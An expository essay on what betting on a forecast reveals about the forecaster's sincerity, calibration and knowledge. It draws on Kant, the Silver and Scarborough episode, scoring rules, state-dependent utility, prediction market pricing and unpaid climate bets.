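# Betting on the future and credibility: what a stake on the world continuing says about a forecast

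## What it means to bet on a forecast

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who fears that it will soon end the world. Under the terms Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still alive at the start of 2030.

Caplan is willing to part with 100 dollars for thirteen years, and Yudkowsky is willing to take 100 dollars now and owe more later. Neither fact seems like much of an argument about extinction. Yet many people take a forecaster more seriously for having made such a bet, and even more seriously for having won a few.

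In a bet on a forecast, two people who disagree about a future event each put up something of value, and the outcome determines who keeps it. The idea that forecasters should bet on their forecasts goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, and several American economists now urge their colleagues to do so.

### Stake, odds and settlement

Suppose Ann thinks a bill has a fair chance of becoming law this year and Ben thinks it has almost none. Ann puts up 20 dollars, Ben puts up 80, and whoever is right takes the whole 100. The sum each person risks is their stake. The ratio between the stakes gives the odds, here 4 to 1 against the bill. Settlement is the procedure for deciding who has won. It specifies the date, the record they will consult, and the person who rules if the wording is unclear.

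Let *p* be the probability that the bill passes. Ann wins 80 dollars with probability *p* and loses 20 with probability 1 − *p*, so her average gain is 80*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 20. The bet's implied probability is the value of *p* at which she breaks even, which is 20%. In general, it is a bettor's own stake divided by the sum of the two stakes. If Ann thinks the probability is 35%, she expects to gain 15 dollars, and if she thinks it is 10%, she expects to lose 10. Ben gains what Ann loses, so both have reason to accept the bet if her probability is above 20% and his is below it.

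Ann may well think that the bill will fail. Someone who hears only that she "bet on the bill" will get her view wrong, because the odds carry the information and the choice of side means little without them. (The 100 and 200 dollars of the extinction bet do not yield a probability by this simple division, since thirteen years of interest lie between the two payments.)

### Three senses of credibility

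People who call a forecaster credible can mean at least three things. He may be sincere, meaning he believes what he says. He may be calibrated, meaning his stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in five of the events he puts at 20% occur. Or he may be knowledgeable, meaning he can tell which events will happen and which won't.

A forecaster can be calibrated, knowledgeable or sincere without being all three. Suppose it rains in a city on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. A second forecaster says 50% on half of the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. She is no better calibrated than he is, but she knows something about which days will be wet. A prophet who gives away his house before the appointed doomsday is plainly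 sincere, but his neighbours learn nothing about the date from his doing so. An executive who predicts success for a product he knows will flop is knowledgeable but insincere.

Many things can count as evidence about a forecaster: a bet he accepts or declines, a run of wins, the way he saves and borrows, even the fact that everyone is still here. It is worth asking which of the three each one bears on, because people often start with evidence that a forecaster is sincere and conclude that he is knowledgeable, without justifying the step.

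### Kant's touchstone

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant uses betting to test how firmly someone believes something. He distinguishes opining, believing and knowing. Someone who opines is aware that his grounds are insufficient. Someone who believes is sure in himself but grants that his grounds would not settle the matter for everybody, and someone who knows has grounds sufficient in both respects. People who have only talked themselves into a view sound just like people with a firm belief, and Kant calls betting the "usual touchstone" for telling them apart. A man may state his opinions as if he could not be wrong, but "a bet disconcerts him." He will happily risk one ducat. At ten he notices that he may be mistaken, and he grows very timid if he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life.

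Caplan quotes Kant's passage on betting with approval in *A Bet Disconcerts Him*, on his blog Bet On It. The wager in Kant's story shows the man how sure he is and reveals doubts he had not noticed. Kant has a separate test for the quality of the man's grounds, which is to present them to other people and see whether those people find them valid too. As Kant describes it, betting tests sincerity, with the useful side effect of reducing overconfidence.

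Kant writes that he would bet everything he had on there being inhabitants on at least one of the planets we see, if some experience could settle the question. There is no reason to doubt that he meant it, but he risked nothing by saying it, because nobody could settle the bet at the time. Spacecraft have since visited those planets and found no inhabitants.

Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, sets out the logic of betting as a touchstone of belief. If firm belief implies a willingness to bet, then a person who refuses the bet does not firmly believe. A person who accepts may or may not believe, so on this reading the test can only reveal a lack of firm belief. Even that depends on the initial premise, and a sincere person can have plenty of reasons not to bet.

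### Nate Silver's offer and the tax on bullshit

The modern slogan for the practice came out of the 2012 American presidential election. That autumn the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the FiveThirtyEight blog at *The New York Times*, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election, and soon afterwards raised it to 80.9%. Joe Scarborough, a conservative television host, thought the race was a toss-up and called Silver a partisan "joke", as The Week reported in *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*.

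On 1 November Silver offered Scarborough a 1,000-dollar bet on the result. According to HuffPost (2012), Scarborough proposed instead that they both donate to the Red Cross regardless of the result. Silver doubled the sum. Scarborough then agreed to donate 1,000 dollars after a reader offered to match it. HuffPost doesn't report that he accepted the bet, so the wager behind the slogan may only have been an offer.

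International Business Times reported that the loser would pay the charity, while The Week reported that the winner would, but the stakes were equal in both accounts. If each man counted the other's loss as his own gain, the bet broke even at 50%. Silver's offer was therefore consistent with any probability above 50%, and he could have made it at 55% as well as at 80.9%. Scarborough, who called it a toss-up, would have expected to gain nothing on average, so avoiding the bet was consistent with his view too. This made even money close to useless in a dispute over whether the probability was 50% or 80%. Had Silver risked $65 against Scarborough's $35, Silver would have expected to gain about $16 and Scarborough $15, each by his own estimate of the probability, so either man would have found it awkward to refuse.

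Margaret Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor, objected on other grounds. She granted that Silver had the stronger statistical argument. But she called the offer "a bad idea" because it helped critics who wanted to portray him as a partisan trying to sway the result, and because he had given up the right to answer only to his own standards when he joined the paper.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replied on the blog Marginal Revolution with *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He took Sullivan's worry to be that a bet gives Silver an interest in the election, and answered that a well-designed bet need not. Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, then between 3 and 4 to 1, so a coin flip could decide which. Tabarrok thought it would be better still for the newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary at those odds on a randomly chosen side, and tell him which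 side only after the election. That would remove any reason for Silver to care who won while giving him, Tabarrok thought, every reason to care about accuracy.

Choosing Silver's side of the bet by coin flip removes his interest in who wins the election, but it also removes the average cost of publishing a false number. Suppose he publishes 80% for Obama while privately believing 60%. On a pot of 100 dollars, the Obama side risks 80 to win 20, so by his own estimate he loses 20 dollars on average. The Romney side risks 20 to win 80, so he gains 20 on average. A fair coin flip between the two gives him an average of zero, which is also what he would expect if he published his real belief. Letting a critic choose the side would restore the cost, since a critic who guessed the truth would take the Romney side and leave Silver with the Obama side.

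Tabarrok closes by claiming that "the willingness to bet signals honest belief", and then calls the tax a tribute that bullshitters pay to people with genuine knowledge. The first claim is about sincerity and the second is about knowledge. Caplan makes both claims in *The Silence of the Bets*, where he calls bets a very good way to discover both what people really think and who is right. Better-informed bettors may well win money over a long series of bets, but in any single bet on an 80% favourite, a bettor who has the probability exactly right still has a one in five chance of losing.

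Other economists objected to the slogan. Noah Smith argued, in a post excerpted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, that a bet which offsets a risk the bettor already carries need not show what he believes. Tabarrok answered in Marginal Revolution (2013) that most bets are too peculiar to offset in another market, and that the tax also works by reducing the supply of bullshit. Tyler Cowen, his co-author on the blog, feared that an obligation to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* Caplan narrowed this to a tax on thinking out loud and then refusing to back down under constructive criticism. That seems too narrow, because a duty to bet weighs most on people who are short of money, which has little to do with whether they are wrong.

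Sullivan's view has prevailed in newsrooms. Sorbara (2026), in *Why We Changed Our Code of Ethics to Address Prediction Markets*, explains why the investigative outlet ProPublica now forbids all its employees to bet on news events in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Readers would distrust a journalist who stood to profit from the story. *The New York Times* also has a broad ban, according to SAN's *Why newsrooms are banning journalists from betting in prediction markets*. Part of the concern is inside information, where the objection is to people betting on what they already know will happen.

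### Scoring a probability

After Obama won, Scarborough gave money to the charity AmeriCares in Silver's name and published what he called a "(semi) apology", according to TheWrap. But the win was weaker evidence for Silver's forecast than the apology suggested. Silver's forecast made an Obama victory about 1.6 times as probable as Scarborough's did, so a reader who had found the two equally plausible before the election should have favoured Silver's by about 62 to 38 afterwards. Knight Science Journalism had pointed out before the vote that there would be only one election, and that Silver's model would still be worth keeping if Obama lost it.

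Judging stated probabilities takes many forecasts and a formula for scoring them, but a simple formula can reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% can expect an average penalty of 0.32 for saying 80%, but only 0.20 for saying 100%. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe.

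Two such rules are in wide use. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, (*f* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 80%, the possible reports compare as follows.

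| Report | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.59 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

The expected Brier score for an honest report of 80% is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and reporting a higher or lower number makes it worse. The expected logarithmic score is also best when the report is honest. The two rules differ at extreme probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, almost the same despite the tenfold disagreement. Their logarithmic scores are −4.61 and −6.91, a difference that matters a good deal for forecasts of rare disasters.

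An average score reflects both calibration and knowledge. In the rainy city, the man who says 30% every day averages a Brier score of 0.21, and his better-informed rival averages 0.17. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from knowledge. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but that doesn't prove they did so.

Tabarrok's coin toss partly works, by the same arithmetic. With a pot of one dollar at a published probability *f*, Silver wins or loses 1 − *f* if Obama wins, and wins or loses *f* if Obama loses. In each case the coin decides whether he wins or loses, so his average gain is zero whatever he publishes. But the average of his squared gain is his expected Brier score. If Silver dislikes risk, he would therefore want to publish the probability he believes. If he is indifferent to risk, the bet would give him no reason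 to care which number he publishes.

Both rules need an outcome and someone to record it, so a forecast of human extinction can be scored only if extinction does not happen. A forecaster who said 80% would then get a Brier score of 0.64, and one who said 0% would get a perfect score of zero. Forecasters therefore get the best score by reporting 0% whatever they believe, which means the rule is no longer proper.

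## What accepting or refusing a bet shows about a belief

Kant used a bet to test a man's existing belief. Two twentieth-century thinkers went further and measured belief itself by willingness to bet. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey held that the strength of a person's belief is the extent to which he will act on it. The established way to measure this, he wrote, is to offer the person bets and find the worst odds he will take. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability as a price. If Ann would either buy or sell for $35 a ticket that pays $100 if a bill passes, her probability that the bill will pass is 35%.

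From the start, Ramsey thought the method sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich and because some people enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake. By 1929 he had also stopped reading his theory as psychology. In a postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he recast it as a consistency condition on people who act to maximise expected utility, the average value to them of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, points out that Ramsey and the French mathematician Émile Borel, who had a similar idea in 1924, both required that people be able to observe the event, since otherwise nobody can settle the bet.

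A person's betting prices can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose Ann will pay 60 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if it stays dry. If Ben sells her both, she spends 120 dollars and collects 100 whatever the weather. A set of bets that loses money in every outcome is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that people who will trade at their stated prices can avoid one only if those prices obey the rules of probability. Prices can obey these rules and still be inaccurate. A man who prices the ticket for rain in the Sahara at 90 dollars and the ticket for a dry day at 10 is safe from a Dutch book, but he will lose money on most days if people trade with him.

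### What one bet can show

De Finetti's bettor names a price and must then be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price, whereas ordinary people are offered a bet and accept or refuse it. Accepting gives only a bound on the probability they have in mind, as with Silver's offer to Scarborough. If Ann bets that the bill will pass at an implied probability of 20%, she might think its chances are 21% or 95%.

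If she refuses, she may still put the chances above 20%, because she may want a margin before she bets at all. That is the likelier explanation if she also refuses the other side of the bet, since without a margin she would refuse both sides only if she put the chances at exactly 20%. For example, she might back the bill at an implied probability of 20% only if she thought it had at least a 35% chance, and oppose it only if she thought it had at most a 5% chance. Refusing both sides would then show only that her estimate is between 5% and 35%, and an observer who doesn't know her margin can't say how wide that range is.

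### Reasons to bet or refuse that have nothing to do with the forecast

Let *q* be the probability implied by a bet's odds, *p* the bettor's own probability, and *S* the sum of the two stakes. The bettor's expected gain is (*p* − *q*)*S*. Someone who cared only about this gain would accept the bet only if *p* were at least *q*, but people care about other things too, so acceptance doesn't prove that *p* is that high.

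Risk aversion can lead someone to refuse a bet even when she thinks the odds favor her. Clara owns 1,000 dollars and thinks a team has a 60% chance of winning. An even-money bet of 500 dollars would gain her 100 dollars on average. Suppose that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. Losing would halve her wealth, which undoes one doubling, while winning would raise it to 1,500 dollars, which is worth only 0.585 of a doubling. Weighted by her probabilities, the possible gain is worth 0.6 × 0.585, or 0.35, and the possible loss 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, so she refuses. She would accept only if her probability were above 63%. For a stake of 10 dollars, the threshold falls to just above 50%. Risk aversion also distorts the probabilities people report under scoring rules. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts that Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that risk-averse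 forecasters under a quadratic rule such as the Brier score report probabilities closer to uniform, which on a yes-or-no question means closer to 50%.

A small stake makes it easy to bet insincerely. A millionaire who gives an event a 20% chance can bet 10 dollars on it at even money and lose 6 dollars on average, a low price for appearing to believe it will happen. The stake therefore has to be small enough that the bettor doesn't fear losing it, but large enough that he would mind. That range, if it exists, depends on his wealth and temperament, which outsiders seldom know.

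A sensible person also considers why someone is offering the bet. Suppose Clara thinks a company has a 60% chance of shipping its product by June, and a stranger offers to bet against it at even money. Suppose also that half of such strangers know whether the product will be late and offer the bet only when it will, while the other half know nothing and always offer it. In 100 such cases, Clara would get 30 offers from the 60 cases where the product ships on time and 40 from the 40 where it is late. The product therefore ships on time in only 30 of the 70 cases where she gets an offer, or 43%, so she is right to refuse the bet even though she sincerely believed the chance was 60%.

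In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a much more general result, the no-trade theorem. It concerns rational traders who started from the same probabilities, have already shared out their risks as well as they can, and then each learn something in private. If it is common knowledge among them that everyone is willing to make a certain bet, none of them can strictly gain from it by their own estimate. This is because each trader, like Clara, treats the others' willingness as evidence about what they have learned.

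People do bet, so some of the conditions must fail. Perhaps the bettors started from different assumptions, or each thinks he is the better judge, or they like betting. None of these gives us much reason to think that either bettor is well informed. A forecaster can also refuse a bet because he is modest about what he knows, and most of us would want that modesty in a forecaster.

People also take bets to hedge. A homeowner pays 1,000 dollars for a policy that pays 200,000 if her house burns down. Read as a bet, the policy implies a 0.5% probability of fire. She may well think the true figure is 0.2% and expect to lose 600 dollars, so her purchase doesn't show that she predicts a fire. Noah Smith, in the post excerpted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, uses the term "Fundamental Error of Risk" for judging a single asset or bet apart from everything else its owner holds. This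 error is hard to avoid with experts because their holdings are usually private. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of small investors who copy institutions' forecasts without seeing what those institutions already own.

Finally, people bet to be seen betting. Economists call an act a costly signal if people who have some quality lose little by it and people who only pretend to have it lose a lot. A public bet can work this way. Suppose two people can each stake 100 dollars at even money on an event. One believes it has a 70% chance and expects to gain 40 dollars on average. The other claims to believe 70% but really believes 30%, and expects to lose 40 on average. If the attention is worth 100 dollars to each of them, the bluffer still comes out 60 ahead, so he bets too and an onlooker can't tell them apart. To deter him, each stake would have to exceed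 250 dollars, because he expects to lose 40% of his stake on average. The embarrassment of losing in public also deters him, though perhaps not by much if he expects everyone to have forgotten by the time the bet is settled.

Reputation can also keep people from betting. Some think betting is undignified, and a ProPublica reporter who declines to bet on an election is following her employer's rules. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, observes that bets are suited to measuring belief because a bettor normally tries only to profit from how events turn out, not to influence them. This condition doesn't hold when someone bets to draw attention to a cause.

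### The man whose wife is ill

The most serious problem is that a given sum may be worth more to a bettor in some outcomes than in others. This problem remains even if he is indifferent to risk and publicity, faces nobody better informed and has nothing to hedge. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one set of probabilities explains them, assuming that a given sum is worth the same to him whatever happens. The game theorist Robert Aumann questioned that assumption in a letter published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*.

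Aumann's example concerned a man with a sick wife. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Before deciding, she asks a decision theorist to find out his expert opinion by offering him bets. He thinks her chances are even. But because he is her husband, the value he places on money depends on whether she survives, which is an example of state-dependent utility.

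Suppose Mr Smith would carry on if his wife died, but enjoy everything half as much. A dollar would then be worth half as much to him, so if he thinks her chances are even, he will risk up to two dollars to win one on her survival. The decision theorist infers from the bet that he puts her chances at two in three, and Mrs Smith bases her decision on that figure even though her husband believes her chances are only one in two.

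Bets would reveal some of the other reactions Baccelli considers. Suppose bereavement would make the husband cautious, so that *x* dollars would be worth only √*x* to him. He thinks his wife has a 50% chance of dying and a 10% chance of surviving and going home within a week. If the prize for a correct guess is 100 dollars, he prefers to bet that she goes home within a week, since 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is 5. If the prize is 9 dollars, he prefers to bet on her death, by 1.5 to 0.9. He appears to change his mind about which event is more likely when the prize changes, so an attentive observer would know that something was wrong. But if bereavement would instead halve his enjoyment of everything, his choices would meet all of Savage's conditions, and no further bets of this kind on the operation would expose the error.

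Savage granted that the problem was serious, but in his reply to Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, he wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

### Why odds reveal only a product

The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to an event. Let an extra dollar be worth *a* to him if the event happens and *b* if it doesn't. He stakes a small sum *x* on the event to win *y*. He accepts if *pay* is greater than (1 − *p*)*bx*, and breaks even when the two are equal. At that point the bet's implied probability *q*, which is *x*/(*x* + *y*), satisfies

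*q* / (1 − *q*) = *pa* / ((1 − *p*)*b*).

An observer who finds a bettor's break-even point learns *q* and therefore the value of the right-hand side. But *p* appears there only multiplied by *a*, and 1 − *p* only multiplied by *b*, so the observer can't separate the bettor's belief from how much he values money in each outcome. A bettor who breaks even at 20% may believe the event is 20% likely and value money equally in both outcomes. He may instead believe it is 50% likely and value money a quarter as much if it happens, or believe it is 80% likely and value money a sixteenth as much. He may also believe it is only 5% likely but need money badly if it happens, and so value it 4.75 times as much. He would make the same small bets in all of these cases.

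Hedging fits the same equation. Suppose every doubling of wealth is worth the same to an investor, who will have 50,000 dollars if the market crashes and 100,000 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to her after a crash. If she thinks a crash has a 20% chance, she will be indifferent to a small bet on one at odds that imply a 33% chance. The value she puts on a dollar depends on how much money she has, whereas Mr Smith would value money less after his wife's death however much of it he had.

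Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler examined such cases in a 1988 paper, reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* in a collection by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). They compared three ways to elicit an expert's probability: scoring rules, promissory notes that pay if the event happens, and lotteries, in which the expert compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize at a known chance. If every extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, all three recover the expert's belief. If not, but the expert has no other stake in the event, the lottery still works, while the other two become accurate only as the payments shrink towards zero. If the expert also has another stake in the event, all three can give a false probability.

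The distortion is especially large in a market at equilibrium. An investor who can trade freely on a crash keeps buying or selling until one more small bet at the market's odds is worth nothing to her. If she is then asked for her break-even odds, she will give the market's odds, whatever probability she assigns to a crash.

If money is worthless when the event happens, *a* is zero, so the right-hand side and *q* are also zero for any *p* below 1. Someone who gives the event a 1% chance and someone who gives it 99% will both pay nothing for a ticket that pays when it happens. In Baccelli's example, a political expert expects a candidate to win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. Her bets would suggest that she thinks he can't win.

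The end of the world is the extreme case. A man who is 99% sure that it will come this year can willingly stake 1,000 dollars to win one dollar on the world's survival. He gains a dollar if the world survives, and if it ends he loses money he could never have spent. An onlooker would think he was at least 99.9% confident that the world will survive. In this case, accepting a bet shows as little about what someone believes as refusing one does.

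### What better bets can repair

Defenders of betting can fairly reply that nobody has to rely on one wager between friends. An observer can address different problems by offering several bets at different odds, keeping the stakes small, or looking at trades in an anonymous market.

| Problem | Several bets | Small stakes | Anonymous market |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet gives only a bound | Narrow the range | No help | Helps if a trader names prices on both sides |
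| Risk aversion | Can measure it | Nearly remove it | No help |
| Stakes too small to matter | Help if the losses add up | Make it worse | Helps if traders can stake more |
| Fear of a better-informed opponent | No help | Limit the loss, not the fear | Can make it worse |
| Hedging | No help | No help | No help |
| Betting for publicity | No help | Make bluffing cheaper | Removes most of it |
| Money worth less in one outcome | Reveal some cases | No help | No help |
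| Money worthless in one outcome | No help | No help | No help |

In the simple case of the first row, if Ann accepts a bet at an implied probability of 30% and takes the other side at 40%, her belief lies between the two, other things being equal. Several bets can also show how she values money. In *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank require that if a bettor values a sum midway between two others when she bets on one event, she also does so when she bets on a different event. If she meets this requirement, an analyst can estimate her attitude to money separately from her beliefs. The cautious Mr Smith would not meet it, but the Mr Smith who would enjoy everything half as much would, because halving every value leaves the midpoints unchanged.

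Anonymity removes the audience, but it also hides the opponent, who may be an insider. Clara's worry needs a different solution, such as having a neutral party draw the odds at random so that the offer carries no information.

Tsakas has an ingenious proposal for handling state-dependent utility, which is to offer bets on something other than the event in question. His example is a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within the year. He is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug, and nobody tells her whether he got it. She cares a great deal whether he recovers but, given that outcome, doesn't care whether he took the drug. Tsakas would offer her some bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he got the drug, so its value doesn't affect which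 bets she prefers.

Suppose her bets that he got the drug break even at 70% if he recovers and at 40% if he doesn't. Her overall probability of recovery, *r*, must then satisfy 0.7*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* is one third. She therefore gives him a 20% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial.

This works as long as money has some value to her in both outcomes. If it were worthless to her while he stayed paralysed, she would accept any bet that counted only in that case, and the 40% would be unknown. The equation would then have two unknowns, and we could conclude only that she puts the chance of recovery at no more than about 71%.

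Researchers still disagree about how far the problem can be solved. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues against the common view that it is solvable only when the bettor can influence the outcome. In his earlier paper, however, he held that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as what Mr Smith would prefer if the surgical odds were different. Offering him money can't reveal those preferences, so someone has to ask him and decide whether to believe his answer, which is the difficulty that betting was supposed to remove. People who bet on the end of the world try to get around the problem by having one side pay in advance, while money is still worth something.

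## Bets that take years to settle

Bets on elections pay out within months, but a bet on the climate or the world economy can take ten or twenty years to settle. The wait causes problems even when both bettors expect to be alive at the end and to have a use for the money. Their stakes could be earning interest elsewhere, the loser may decide not to pay, and events may turn out in a way that the bet's wording doesn't cover.

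### The cost of tying up money

Suppose a prediction market sells a Yes ticket, which pays one dollar if an event happens within *T* years, and a No ticket, which pays one dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the two prices add up to a dollar, and if Yes costs *p*, No costs 1 − *p*. Dora is certain that the event won't happen. If she buys No, she turns 1 − *p* into one dollar after *T* years. If she puts the same money into government bonds at a yearly interest rate *r*, she ends up with (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)ᵀ. Betting is therefore the better choice only if

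*p* > 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)ᵀ.

At 4% interest, the threshold is 3.8% for a one-year bet and 32.4% for a ten-year bet. Dora therefore has no financial reason to bet against something she considers impossible over ten years until the price implies almost a one in three chance. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so a Yes ticket and a No ticket are together worth 68 cents, but the market charges a dollar for the pair.

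Nobody with ordinary motives would buy the Yes ticket at that price either. The 32.4 cents it costs would grow to 48 cents in bonds over ten years, so a buyer needs to think the event has at least a 48% chance. Anyone who puts the chance between zero and 48% does better to stay out, and quite possibly nobody trades.

In March 2025 Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, listed the question of whether Jesus Christ would return that year, which isolates this effect fairly well. Traders put more than $100,000 on it in three days, and the price of Yes levelled off at 3%. The market had about nine months left, and with Treasury bills yielding about 4%, the formula gives a threshold of 2.9%. Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, pointed out that a bettor could still win $13,000 by backing No. But the bettor would have to lock up more than a million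 dollars until the end of the year, for a return of about 1%.

Neyman was more puzzled by who was buying Yes. He doubted that people who expect an imminent Second Coming trade on Polymarket, or that several people would spend hundreds of dollars each on a joke, and he thought the chance of a wrong ruling was well below 3%. A friend who trades there suggested that the Yes buyers were expecting the No holders to run short of cash. Suppose a trader pays 97 cents for No in March. In November he can buy a ticket on the New York mayoral election for 70 cents that he thinks is worth 85. He sells his No for 95 cents, losing two cents, because he expects to make about 20 by moving the money to the election. A Yes buyer who paid 3 cents can then sell for 5, a 67% profit, even if he doesn't expect the Second Coming.

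Something similar happened around the 2024 presidential election. Traders priced Kamala Harris's chance of winning Kentucky at about 0.3% in late October and about 1.5% on election day, because people holding bets against her there wanted cash for other bets. Neyman, following Nate Silver's model, put her real chance at 0.1%. The evidence about the Jesus market is less direct. A commenter on Neyman's post relays a prominent trader's claim that he knows the largest Yes holders, and that their reasons are the demand for cash and the rewards Polymarket pays to traders who keep offers open.

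By the end of the year people had wagered $3.3 million. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reported the return on No in its headline. Insiders jokingly call the contract the "Jesus bond", according to PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don’t Want You to Know*. The price tracker Polyguana's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* showed the 2026 market at 4% with 290 days to run, which works out at 5.3% a year for anyone betting No. Once in 2026 the price nearly doubled within hours. The outlet InGame attributed this to traders buying Yes to push up a derivative, a second contract whose value depends on the first.

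The same arithmetic distorts prices on serious questions. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) analyzes the effect for traders who care only about expected gain and earn no interest on their stakes. If a contract is priced at 80 cents and traders want at least a 10% return by settlement, a buyer needs to think the event has at least an 88% chance. Someone betting against it puts up 20 cents and needs to think it has at most a 78% chance. The buyer's threshold is eight points above the price and the seller's is only two below, so the delay usually deters more buyers than sellers, and the price falls. At 20 cents it deters more sellers and the price rises, so long-dated prices drift toward 50%.

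Page and Clemen checked this against 1,787 markets and more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, a prediction market, from 2002 to 2007. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger in prices more than 100 days before settlement, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that nobody will trade at extreme prices far from settlement, but people did. Page and Clemen suspect that some of those traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to move the price. They could only guess at why the bias was so much larger in political markets.

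The obvious remedy is to pay interest on the stakes. Intrade did so at a bank rate for balances above $20,000, and the bias remained. Page and Clemen suggest that good traders want more than a bank pays, since someone who makes 2% on each bet can earn over 10% from five bets in a row with the same money. Some platforms, including Kalshi, have since begun to pay interest on open positions. This should bring the price of an impossible event close to zero if enough traders would otherwise hold government bonds. It does less for traders who can earn higher returns elsewhere. If Dora can make 10% a year elsewhere and the market adds 4% a year to the winner's dollar, her ten-year threshold falls only from 61% to 43%.

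### Getting the loser to pay

Two people who shake hands on a bet avoid this cost, since each keeps his money until the bet is settled. They take on counterparty risk instead, the chance that the loser cannot or will not pay.

In 2005 the climate scientist James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, $10,000 at even money that the world would be warmer in 2012–2017 than in 1998–2003. The earlier period included 1998, an exceptionally hot year, which helped the Russians. Annan still won by a quarter of a degree, according to the blog post *Climate bets* (2018). In *The bet - final outcome*, Annan (2018) reported that Bashkirtsev refused to pay and Mashnich wouldn't answer his emails. Bashkirtsev offered a new bet, which he promised to honor. According to Waldman (2018), in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, it was for $100,000 and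 Annan declined. Neither physicist answered Waldman's questions, so the account of the refusal comes only from Annan. They still had not paid in February 2021, when Gavin Schmidt reviewed the history of climate bets in *Don’t climate bet against the house* (2021).

Annan wrote that he had always seen non-payment as the biggest uncertainty, and had hoped that the physicists would value their reputations above the money. If he had thought they were only 50% likely to pay after losing, he would have been risking 10,000 dollars for a prize worth 5,000 to him, and would have needed a 67% chance of winning to break even, instead of 50%. An honest bettor who accepts a bet despite doubting that his opponent will pay must therefore be more confident than the odds imply. An opponent who doesn't intend to pay risks only embarrassment, and can accept any odds whatever he believes. Schmidt concluded that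 once people make bets they don't mean to honor, betting no longer separates claims made in good faith from those made in bad faith.

Some losers do pay. Hugh Ellsaesser bet the climate scientist James Hansen $100 in 1989 that there would be no new temperature record within three years, and paid in January 1991. Pierre Gosselin, a blogger who expected cooling, paid his share of a later bet, though many of the readers who had joined him did not. Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* describes a $25 bet on whether a nuclear attack would kill ten or more people by October 2021. The loser, Chris Koresko, wrote to remind the winner, although their terms voided the bet if neither remembered it.

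Forecasters can also use fear of default as an excuse for demanding long odds, but the odds limit how much that fear can explain. Richard Lindzen, a physicist who rejects mainstream climate science, had said that temperatures would fall over the first two decades of the century. Annan told Waldman that Lindzen would bet on it only at 50 to 1, winning $10,000 if temperatures fell and paying $200 if they rose. On those terms, Lindzen would break even if the chance of cooling were about 2%. If he had thought Annan had a 50% chance of defaulting, the break-even chance would have been just under 4%, still far lower than the chance someone who expected cooling would give it.

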